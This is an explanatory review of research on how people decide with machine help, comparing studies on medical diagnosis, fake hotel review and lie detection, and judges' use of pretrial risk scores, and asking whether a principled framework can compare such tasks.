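# Can a Principled Framework Compare Human-AI Decision Tasks?

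## What is the question, and why is it hard to compare these tasks?

In a human-AI decision task, a person makes the final decision after seeing a prediction or other help from a machine. For example, a judge might read a computed risk score before ruling on bail, a doctor might consult a chatbot before settling on a diagnosis, or a website moderator might see a warning that a review looks fake. Law, professional duty or caution often keeps a person in charge of such decisions, so it matters how well people decide with this help. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this, but the results disagree and usually come from different tasks.

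Two randomized trials of GPT-4, a chatbot model from OpenAI, illustrate the difficulty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians a set of challenging cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 along with their ordinary reference tools, and half had only the ordinary tools. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care, and GPT-4 raised their scores. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review comparing the two trials, puts the gain at 6.5 percentage points. It lists the task, the available information, the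 scoring and the style of interaction as possible reasons the results differed. The results may not conflict, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on diagnosis ran from −4 to 8 points, which includes 6.5.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closer to isolating the task. They ran one design on fake hotel reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, with the same interface and the same pool of paid online workers. They also scripted the machine's answers so that every participant who had help saw exactly 22 right answers out of 30 (73%), although they told participants that the machine was right 90% of the time. Some people worked alone, some saw the machine's answer, and some also saw a note on the kinds of item that the machine often got wrong.

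The machine's answer alone did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. With the notes added, the outcome depended on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews, better than people alone but worse than the machine. On the birds, it rose from 81% to 90%, better than either people or the machine alone. On the satellite images, where people already scored around 90% unaided, the help made no significant difference.

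Each group had only about 25 people, so these numbers are rough, and the bird result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The review task uses text and has two possible answers, while the bird task uses pictures and has ten. People are also poor at spotting fake reviews and good at naming birds. Even if the results hold, any of these differences could explain them, and three tasks are too few to tell which one does.

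### The usual experiment

A complete experiment measures how well the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine perform on the same cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reduces the set-up to four variables: the true state of the case, the human's judgment, the machine's output and the final decision. The true state, or ground truth, is the outcome or label used to judge whether a decision is right or wrong.

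Suppose that on 100 cases with two possible answers each, a person alone gets 70 right, a machine alone gets 80, and the person with the machine gets 76. The performance margin is the machine's performance alone minus the person's, on the same cases and the same measure, so here it is 10 points. It is negative when the person is better. Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone, as happens here. Synergy means that they do better together than the better of the two alone, which doesn't happen here because the machine alone gets 80. Some researchers, including Cabrera and colleagues, call synergy "complementarity".

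Reliance is how often, and in which cases, a person follows the machine's advice. Two people can follow it equally often and still differ in accuracy because they follow it in different cases. Suppose the machine is right on 80 of 100 cases. One person follows it on 70 of those 80 and on 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. That person follows it 84 times and gets 70 + 6 = 76 answers right. A second person also follows it 84 times, but on 77 of the cases where it is right and only 7 of those where it is wrong. This person gets 77 + 13 = 90 right, compared with the machine's 80.

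More generally, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *p* the share of its right answers that the person follows, and *q* the share of its wrong answers that the person follows. On a two-answer task, the accuracy of the person with the machine is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). This beats the machine alone only if the person corrects more errors than they add by rejecting right answers. With ten possible answers, beating the machine is harder, since a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. So the form of a task can change the result even when people rely on the machine in the same way.

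Studies can also seem to disagree only because they use different baselines. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that people spot fake hotel reviews better when they see a machine's predictions. Loconte (2025), also studying deception detection, found that human involvement either worsened the machine's performance or made no difference. These findings are compatible, because the first is that people do better with the machine than without it (augmentation), and the second is that they don't improve on the machine alone (no synergy). Lai and Tan's participants also performed worse than the machine, even when they saw its predictions.

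Augmentation without synergy is the usual result. Vaccaro and colleagues found it on average in 2024, when they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of which were not in the earlier analysis. In the newer data, people working with the machine did better than people alone by about 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of person or machine alone by about 0.35. These averages are a poor guide to any particular task, because sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between results in both analyses.

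Missing data also limits any comparison. Only 171 of those 1,955 results include a score for the machine alone. Without that score, nobody can compute the performance margin or check for synergy.

Some of the variation comes from how the experiments were designed rather than from the tasks. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) discusses two experiments on explanations, one favoring similar examples and the other favoring the features behind a prediction. In both, the explanations also carried additional information, so neither experiment settles which type is better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a re-analysis in which explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants got feedback and negative synergy when they did not. Someone who compares a bail experiment without feedback to a diagnosis experiment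 with it may mistake the effect of feedback for an effect of the task.

### Bail, diagnosis and deception

In a bail hearing, a judge decides the terms on which an arrested person may go free before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) treats this as a choice between cash bail and release on the person's "own recognizance", which requires no deposit with the court. Later records show whether a released defendant came back to court and whether they were arrested again, but nobody learns what someone who stayed in jail would have done if released.

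In medical diagnosis, a doctor decides which disease best explains a patient's history, examination and test results. A biopsy, a further test or the course of the illness may later reveal the correct diagnosis, but experiments often rely on the judgment of other doctors. Goh and colleagues used cases from real patients, and physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

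In deception detection, a reader decides whether a text is honest. Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor and were treated as genuine, and paid online workers invented the other half. The researchers know the answer from the start because they know where each review came from.

Even an accuracy figure therefore means something different in each case. For hotel reviews, it covers every item. For bail, it can directly cover only the defendants who went free, whom judges thought safe enough to release. For diagnosis, it may partly measure agreement with other doctors. The people making the decisions also differ, since judges and doctors have years of training, while the participants in the review experiment were online workers who had seen three practice examples.

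### The question Lai and Tan left open

Lai and Tan raised the problem at the end of their paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, when they asked how far their results would generalize. They saw two reasons for doubt. The machine was much better than people at spotting fake reviews (87% against 51%), and people may have started with false beliefs about the task, since most have read reviews online and may think they know what a fake one looks like.

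They wrote that researchers need a framework for comparing tasks in order to cover ones such as bail decisions and medical diagnosis. They thought machine performance and people's prior intuition probably matter, but said it was still an open question whether "there exists a principled framework to reason about these tasks." Their only firm advice was to move beyond simple visual tasks such as recognizing objects.

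Lai and Tan proposed the two factors only as influences on how people interpret a machine's explanations, such as highlighted words in a review. They did not offer a theory of when machine help works or say how to measure prior intuition. A broader term for prior intuition is prior beliefs, meaning what a person believes about the task, the machine or their own skill before seeing the machine's advice.

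The passage omits stakes, meaning what is gained or lost when a decision is right or wrong, and by whom. Stakes are perhaps the most obvious difference between jailing a defendant and misjudging a hotel review. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments in the field, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) included stakes, which they called risk, among four characteristics on which tasks differ. They also asked whether results on medical diagnosis carry over to bail, and answered that the field lacked the frameworks to say and urgently needed them.

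Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, complained in a 2023 blog post that the tasks researchers call "decision making" share no clear structure. Hullman proposed requiring every study to state what is uncertain, which responses the person can choose from, how each response is scored, and what information the person sees.

### What would make a framework principled

Lai and Tan did not define "principled". A list of plausible factors seems too weak a standard, since anyone can add another factor after the next surprising result. Research on human teams offers a stricter one, because it has faced the same problem for much longer. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to designing each experiment to test its own hypothesis, which leaves researchers no way to express how similar two experiments are. They propose first mapping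 the possible experiments as points in a space whose dimensions are the choices a researcher makes, then sampling from that space. *The Task Space* applies this idea to tasks for teams. It also explains that without common dimensions, when a finding fails to carry over, nobody can tell whether the original result was a fluke, one of the experiments was faulty, or the tasks were too different.

Three tests follow from this work, and a framework for human-AI decision tasks should pass all of them.

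One difficulty is that the framework needs dimensions researchers can measure before the experiment. The performance margin can be measured by having some people do the cases without help, running the machine on the same cases, and subtracting one score from the other. But researchers can't use "tasks on which people trust the machine too much" as a dimension, because they can only identify those tasks by running the experiment.

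The framework must also be able to place any task on its dimensions, including tasks its designers never considered, and different researchers should put the same task in roughly the same place. Subject headings fail this requirement because a single heading can cover very different tasks. Medicine, as Lai and colleagues point out, includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating medical notes. More careful categories can fail too. *The Task Space* gives the example of a crossword and an algebra problem, which one established classification groups together and another separates.

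The framework's hardest test is to predict results on tasks that nobody has yet studied. Researchers check this by fitting a model without some tasks, called held-out tasks, and then comparing its predictions with the results on those tasks. Without such a check, it is too easy to explain results afterwards. For example, the contrast between Cabrera and colleagues' review and bird tasks could be explained by human skill, by the use of text versus pictures, or by the number of possible answers. A new picture task that has ten possible answers and that people do badly would separate the skill explanation from the other two.

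A prediction also has to be more accurate than a simpler guess, at the very least the guess that a new task will turn out like the average of the old ones. Because results vary so widely, that guess should be easy to beat. Researchers will keep disagreeing about which dimensions to include, since the choice depends partly on their existing theories, but they can still compare their predictions for a new task.

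## What happens when people get machine help in spotting deception?

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, machine help made people more accurate. When other researchers tried similar help on lies about people's plans, it made almost no difference. The results may differ partly because these hotel reviews are unusually easy for a machine to classify.

### The hotel review experiment

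Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews, half genuine and half deceptive, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of them. Such a classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights of the words in a review to classify it as genuine or deceptive. Their classifier was right on 87% of the remaining 320 reviews.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the same 320 reviews. The conditions differed in what people saw alongside the review, and each had about 80 people. Each person judged 20 reviews and earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each right answer.

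| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The machine's label ("genuine" or "deceptive") | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one of each kind | 69.7% |
| The label and shading on the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Machine alone* | *87.0%* |

The label alone therefore produced augmentation of about 11 points. Even people in the best condition scored 12 points below the machine. Other groups saw the highlighted words or the similar reviews without the label, and did only slightly better than people with no help.

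Lai and Tan also measured what they called trust, the share of reviews on which people gave the machine's answer. In one condition, they showed the machine's label and highlighted random words in the review. These highlights gave no useful information about the review, yet people followed the label significantly more often than people who saw it with no highlights. They followed it 73.4% of the time with random highlights and only modestly more often, 78.7%, with real ones.

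The other odd result came from misstating the machine's accuracy. Some people read that it was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although the labels were the same as before. People who read the 50% figure followed the labels more often, and got more reviews right, than people who read no figure, even though a machine that is right half the time on a two-answer task is no better than a coin toss. The effect disappeared when people also read that 50% means the machine "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Apparently many people hadn't worked out what the percentage implied.

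Useless details such as random highlights could raise accuracy because the machine was so much more accurate than people. Someone who is right 51% of the time gains by copying a machine that is right 87% of the time, whatever the reason for copying it. People were not very good at choosing when to copy. In the condition with real highlights, they were 72.5% accurate and agreed with the machine 78.7% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of its right labels and 74% of its wrong ones. On a task where the machine is worse than the person, the same random highlights would probably do harm. Accuracy alone does not distinguish following a machine often from following it wisely, and other researchers have since rescored the 2019 data using decision theory.

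### Can a tutorial help?

Highlights without a label may have helped so little because people couldn't see why the highlighted words mattered. For example, "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review in this dataset because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether a short tutorial would help people use such patterns. They ran three experiments on the same reviews, with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in each.

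In the first experiment, people took a tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without further help. Some read guidelines drawn from earlier research, for example, that fake reviews contain more superlatives and less detail about physical space. Others practiced on ten reviews, seeing the right answer and the important words after each one. Accuracy reached only about 60%, and just two of the five tutorials led to significantly better accuracy than no training.

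In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and most people also got machine help while judging reviews. Highlighting words in a single color did not significantly change accuracy. Highlighting in two colors, green for words that suggest a genuine review and red for words that suggest a fake, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the machine's label, the guidelines and a statement of the machine's accuracy did not significantly improve on that. Lai and colleagues favor the colored highlights because they leave more of the decision to the person, although a review full of red words comes close to showing the label.

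Of the 320 people who had colored highlights, 26 beat the machine on the 20 reviews they judged, and Lai and colleagues took this as a reason to hope for synergy. But 20 reviews is a small sample. If a person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, someone who is right 70% of the time will by luck beat a machine that is right 86% of the time on about 7% of such sets. The 26 people are 8% of the group, so luck may explain most of the result.

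The third experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. BERT was more accurate on the test reviews (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with the linear classifier's highlights. A wider performance margin therefore doesn't guarantee better help, at least when people see the highlights without the model's prediction.

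### When people overrule the machine

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) studied plans rather than reviews in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*. They asked people online to describe their most important activity outside work in the coming week. Each liar got someone else's activity and had to pretend it was their own. The researchers trained a machine on 80% of the resulting 1,640 statements and had it classify the rest.

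The researchers then had 586 people judge 325 of the statements that the machine had not trained on, using a slider that ran from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". One group worked alone, with the slider starting in the middle. A second group's slider started at the machine's estimate, and they could move it anywhere. A third group's slider also started there, but they could move it only 10 points out of 100 in either direction. About three people in each group judged each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

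The machine was right 69% of the time, and people working alone were right 50% of the time. People who could overrule the machine scored 51%, barely better than people alone. Their verdicts matched the machine's on 47% of statements, the same share as for people who had never seen its estimate. People who could make only small changes to the machine's estimate scored 67%, mainly because they couldn't move far from it.

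People who could overrule the machine were less accurate than the machine alone, which Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest. The machine caught 76% of the lies, while the people caught only 25%. They recognized more of the true statements (76% against the machine's 60%), but not enough to make up for the lies they missed. They also did worse on the 180 statements where the machine's classifications were least certain, scoring 55% to its 62%.

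A machine's answer raised accuracy by about 11 points on hotel reviews and by about 1 point on plans, even though both tasks are deception detection and neither group knew how accurate the machine was. The performance margin was 36 points on the reviews and 19 on the plans, which may explain some of the difference. The format may matter too, because a written verdict is harder to overlook than the starting position of a slider.

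*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) examined when people reject a machine's verdict. In the experiment, 373 people read short accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, along with ratings from a fictitious AI. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and the researchers told each group its figure. They scored performance as the chance that a true account gets a more truthful rating than a lie, where 0.5 is guessing. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the 0.54 that AI scored alone. The experiment can't show whether there was augmentation, because nobody judged the accounts without the AI.

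People especially resisted accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the AI's "deceptive" ratings about 19 points toward truthful on average, but its "truthful" ratings only about 5 points toward deceptive. They also moved further from the AI's rating when it was more confident. This is partly because a more extreme rating leaves more room to move. But the corrections grew with confidence only when the AI rated someone deceptive, so people do seem reluctant to accuse. They had no reward for accuracy, as the psychology news site PsyPost pointed out, and might behave differently if mistakes had consequences for them.

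People may accept a machine's accusation of lying more readily when they have asked for its prediction. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues describe, people who chose to see a lie detector's predictions followed its accusations more often than people who were shown the predictions automatically. Those who asked may already have trusted such tools more.

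### Why the 87% belongs to one dataset

Kleinberg and Verschuere call hotel reviews a "stark outlier" because machines are usually much worse at detecting other lies. They suspect the cause is how researchers built the dataset. The paid workers who invented the fake reviews had never visited the hotels, unlike the travelers who posted the genuine ones on TripAdvisor. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting which group wrote a review, or whether the writer knew the hotel, without detecting dishonesty.

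Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, separated these possibilities using smartphone reviews. They paid phone owners to write honest and dishonest reviews, paid other people to write dishonest reviews of phones they didn't own, and collected verified buyers' reviews from Amazon. When the real and fake reviews both came from paid owners, so that only honesty differed, a classifier was right 60% to 70% of the time, depending on whether the reviews were negative or positive. When the fake reviews came from people who didn't own the phone, accuracy was 66% to 74%. When the real reviews came from Amazon and the fake ones from paid owners, it was 84% to 87%. With both differences present, as in the hotel dataset, it reached about 88%.

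The classifier also told honest Amazon reviews from honest paid ones about as well as it told honest Amazon reviews from paid fakes, so the source of a review was enough to produce most of its apparent success at detecting lies.

This doesn't show exactly how much of the 87% on hotel reviews comes from the source, since it is based on phone reviews and some of the Amazon reviews may be fake. Not knowing the hotel is arguably a fair clue, because people who post fake reviews often haven't stayed there either. The source is harder to defend as a clue, since genuine and fake reviews would appear on the same platform on a real website. Fake reviews written to order may also be a poor guide to the fake reviews found on real websites. Soldner and colleagues cite a study in which fakes written to order differed from fake book reviews that journalists had uncovered on Amazon.

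Lai and Tan warned against reading too much into the machine's accuracy, because someone can copy a genuine review and post it as their own, and no analysis of the text could then tell the two apart.

If the real and fake reviews differed only in honesty, the performance margin might be 10 to 20 points, compared with the 36 that Lai and Tan measured. This is only a guess, because it assumes that people would still do no better than chance, and Soldner and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge their reviews.

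### Does the margin survive a change of topic, speaker or lie?

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent estimate of what machines can do. Across 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies. People without help usually score close to 50%, so machines typically do better by perhaps 24 points, although the two averages don't come from the same cases. Even that margin may be too high, because a quarter of the research reports covered by the paper used the hotel reviews.

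Large language models did not widen the margin. They scored about 1 point below simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models trained specifically to detect lies scored 3.5 points above them. Researchers mostly gave the large models written instructions without training them on examples of lies, which may have lowered their scores. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

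Only about a quarter of the classifiers that Loconte and colleagues catalogued had been tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. On average, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower in such tests, but some changes of dataset reduced it far more. For example, classifiers trained on deceptive opinions have dropped to chance accuracy on deceptive plans.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, report that classifiers do better in the culture or language they were trained on than in others. One reason is that the signs of lying vary by culture. Liars use words such as "I" and "my" less than honest people do in individualistic cultures, but more in collectivist ones.

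Velutharambath and colleagues also tested a different kind of lie. They asked people which of several claims they believed, such as that gluten-free bread is healthier, and had them write one argument for their own view and one for the opposite. The second argument counts as deceptive whether or not the claim is true. They then tried several kinds of classifier on these arguments and on four older datasets, with a final test on topics the classifiers hadn't trained on.

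The best classifiers scored around 0.8, where random guessing gets about 0.5, on an older set of opinions about issues such as abortion and euthanasia. On the new arguments, all of them stayed close to 0.5. Large language models tended to call nearly everything truthful, and larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, were not substantially better. Nobody tested people on these arguments, but if they are also near chance, the performance margin is close to zero.

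Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that lying may leave no reliable trace in text. However, GPT-4o is well behind current models, and some lies contain clues that a model with more factual knowledge could use. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of someone who says they are visiting London and will take the Tube from Stansted Airport, which the Tube doesn't serve. Their machine only counted types of words, so it couldn't have detected the error, but a current language model probably would. Someone who argues insincerely for a true claim makes no such error, so even a model with extensive factual knowledge might find no clue.

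## What happens when judges get risk scores in bail decisions?

In the first randomized trial with real judges, giving them a risk score changed some bail decisions but had no measurable effect on how many defendants missed court or were arrested again. A simulation suggests that a machine could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people. Both could be right, because judges still made the decisions in the trial, while the simulation replaced them with a machine.

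### Predicting and deciding

A bail judge first has to predict whether a person released until trial will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. States differ on which of these risks counts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites New York law as concerned only with missing court, and Arizona and Iowa law as concerned with both risks.

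The judge must then decide whether the risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still disagree about release, because one is more concerned about jailing people unnecessarily. The judge's decision also doesn't always determine whether the defendant stays in jail before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, some defendants given cash bail pay it and leave, while some released on a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities want them held.

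A risk score helps only with the prediction. Court staff in Dane County calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and includes a warning flag for violent crime. A separate formula combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. Unlike the scores, the recommendation therefore reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

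Judges also know things that the score leaves out. In Dane County they always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. This information could help judges improve on the score or mislead them.

### What would the jailed defendants have done?

Researchers who compare a judge with a machine face the selective labels problem, where the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

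Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30. Of the 70 released, 14 miss court. We can't know whether the 30 people in jail would have missed court too, so the judge may have made as few as 14 mistakes or as many as 44. A machine would also jail 30 people, but only 15 of them would be people the judge jailed.

| Judge's decision | Machine's decision | Defendants | Would miss court if released |
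|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 55 | 6 |
| Release | Jail | 15 | 8 |
| Jail | Release | 15 | Unknown (*u*) |
| Jail | Jail | 15 | Unknown |

The judge and the machine can only differ in accuracy on the two middle rows. In the second row, the machine is right about 8 people and the judge about 7. In the third, the judge is right about *u* people and the machine about the other 15 − *u*. The performance margin is therefore 1 + (15 − *u*) − *u*, or 16 − 2*u* points. The machine is 16 points better than the judge if all 15 people in the third row would have come back to court, and 14 points worse if none would have. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because they wouldn't show whether the people in that row would have come back either.

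Jon Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg of the deception studies), Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court, then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. For jailed defendants, they filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

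In one simulation, the machine could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Violent crime and racial disparities in jailing also fell.

The performance margin here is fairly small, even though these percentages sound large. New York judges released roughly three-quarters of defendants, and about 15% of those missed court, or about 11 missed court dates per 100 defendants. Cutting that by a quarter prevents nearly 3. If the jailing rate stays constant, each missed date prevented also means one fewer person in jail who would have returned to court. The margin is therefore at most 5 or 6 points, compared with 36 on the hotel reviews.

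### Checking the simulation against lenient judges

Filling in outcomes from similar defendants could make the machine look better than it is. A judge may have jailed some defendants for reasons missing from their records, such as a threat in the courtroom, and these defendants could be riskier than their records indicate.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used differences in leniency between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 out of 100 people, of whom 20 miss court, while a stricter judge releases 70, of whom 14 miss court. The machine then selects the 15 of those 85 people that it rates riskiest to jail, and 9 of them had missed court. That leaves 70 releases and 11 missed court dates, compared with the stricter judge's 14. Nobody has to guess outcomes, because the machine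 chooses only among people whom the lenient judge released.

This check covers only part of the claim. It tests whether a machine can choose which additional people to jail, but not whether it can safely release people whom even lenient judges hold, which a large cut in jailing may require. The result also combines the machine's choices with those of the lenient judge, who had already picked 15 people to jail. If lenient judges are better at spotting risk, the result overstates the machine's skill.

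Critics also dispute whether judges who depart from predicted risk are making mistakes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia criminal sentencing were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they see them as less to blame. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as bad prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and checked violent crime and racial disparities, but nobody can check everything a judge might care about.

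### The trial in Dane County

The New York simulation compared a machine with judges who never saw its predictions. Imai and colleagues tested what happens when judges do see a score, in a Dane County trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge got a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit.

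The first analysis covered 1,891 people from the trial's first year. Judges released about three-quarters of them on a signature, whether or not they saw the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of nearly the same data, shows that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75% when they had. In most disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose release. Seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, any new crime or a new violent crime.

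Randomization lets researchers measure a change in accuracy despite the selective labels problem. Because defendants are assigned to groups at random, both groups should have about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose 60 out of 100 defendants go free and behave well in the first group, and 64 out of 100 do in the second. The second group must have had four fewer unnecessary bail decisions. If 15 releases go wrong in the first group and 13 in the second, that is two fewer errors of the other kind. The judges in the second group therefore made six fewer errors per 100 cases, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

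This doesn't work for the PSA alone, because it never decided any cases. The researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, they found that following every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed.

That doesn't necessarily mean the PSA predicts worse than a judge. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A stricter cutoff leads to more unnecessary bail even when the predictions behind it are good. It should also lead to fewer releases that go wrong, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it would have.

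Whether judges or the PSA do better also depends on how much each kind of error matters. For new crimes in general, judges are clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a new arrest. If the two errors count equally, the trial doesn't show which is more accurate. For violent crime, an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* puts the threshold at 0.35, so judges do better even if the errors count equally.

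The researchers also gave the information behind the PSA to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. But it is much weaker than current models, and it had neither the police officer's account nor anything the lawyers said.

### Why did nothing change?

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. With more data, they found that the PSA did move judges' decisions modestly toward the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges who saw the PSA released 45% on a signature, while judges who did not see it released 58%.

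However, defendants' behavior did not change significantly. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both uncertain. One is that the PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high risk scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores.

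Their other explanation is that the bail decision had little influence on what defendants did. They estimate that the judge's choice would change whether a defendant missed court or committed a crime for only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect prediction would have had little effect. Lai and Tan's two proposed factors, machine performance and prior intuition, don't cover this. A framework for tasks with real consequences may also need to include how much the decision can change the outcome.

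Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as in use, though judges don't have to follow it.

### Results from other courts

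In some other courts, scores have also changed decisions more clearly than outcomes. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence of less reoffending. In the 2024 version of the study, they report no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. Sentencing differs from bail because the judge is choosing a punishment for someone already found guilty, so predicted risk is arguably an even smaller part of the decision.

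Travis County, Texas, introduced risk scores overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare defendants just before and just after the change. Release without a cash deposit rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial didn't increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

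Supporters of the PSA have more favorable evidence. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*, most studies link the score, together with other reforms, to more releases without an increase in missed court dates or new arrests. The score's effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the research organization MDRC found that most changes in release conditions occurred before staff had completed the PSA report, so its information could have had at most a small effect on judges. Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) has the same limitation, since New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, introduced risk scores alongside changes such as sending people to treatment instead of jail.

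### When a judge overrules the machine

An average over many judges can hide large differences between them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happened when bail judges in one US city overruled a machine's recommendation. They compared each judge with the machine at the same release rate, so that judges wouldn't look like bad predictors just because they prefer to release more people.

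About 90% of the judges did worse than the machine when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% achieved synergy, doing better than the machine in both accuracy and fairness.

This seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where judges made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the PSA would have, but the two studies made different comparisons. The trial compared judges with a recommendation that was stricter than they were, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness. The studies also involved different algorithms and cities.

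The split between judges is hard to explain with a framework that describes only the task. These judges did the same job in the same city, with the same risk-scoring tool, and got opposite results. Such a framework might predict the average result for a court, but it would need information about individual judges to predict which of them should overrule the tool.

### Can online workers stand in for judges?

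Trials in real courts are slow and rare, so researchers have also run experiments with online workers. Green and Chen (2019) had workers read short profiles of defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Imai and colleagues cite this study as a rare earlier test of whether risk scores help people. Only some workers saw a risk score. Those who did still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's.

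As in the hotel reviews, people with help did worse than the machine. This result may not carry over to judges, and training is not the only reason. Green and Chen used only defendants whom a judge had released, which gave them an outcome for every case but left out everyone judges had considered too dangerous to release. The workers also saw only a short profile, so they had little chance of knowing anything the score left out.

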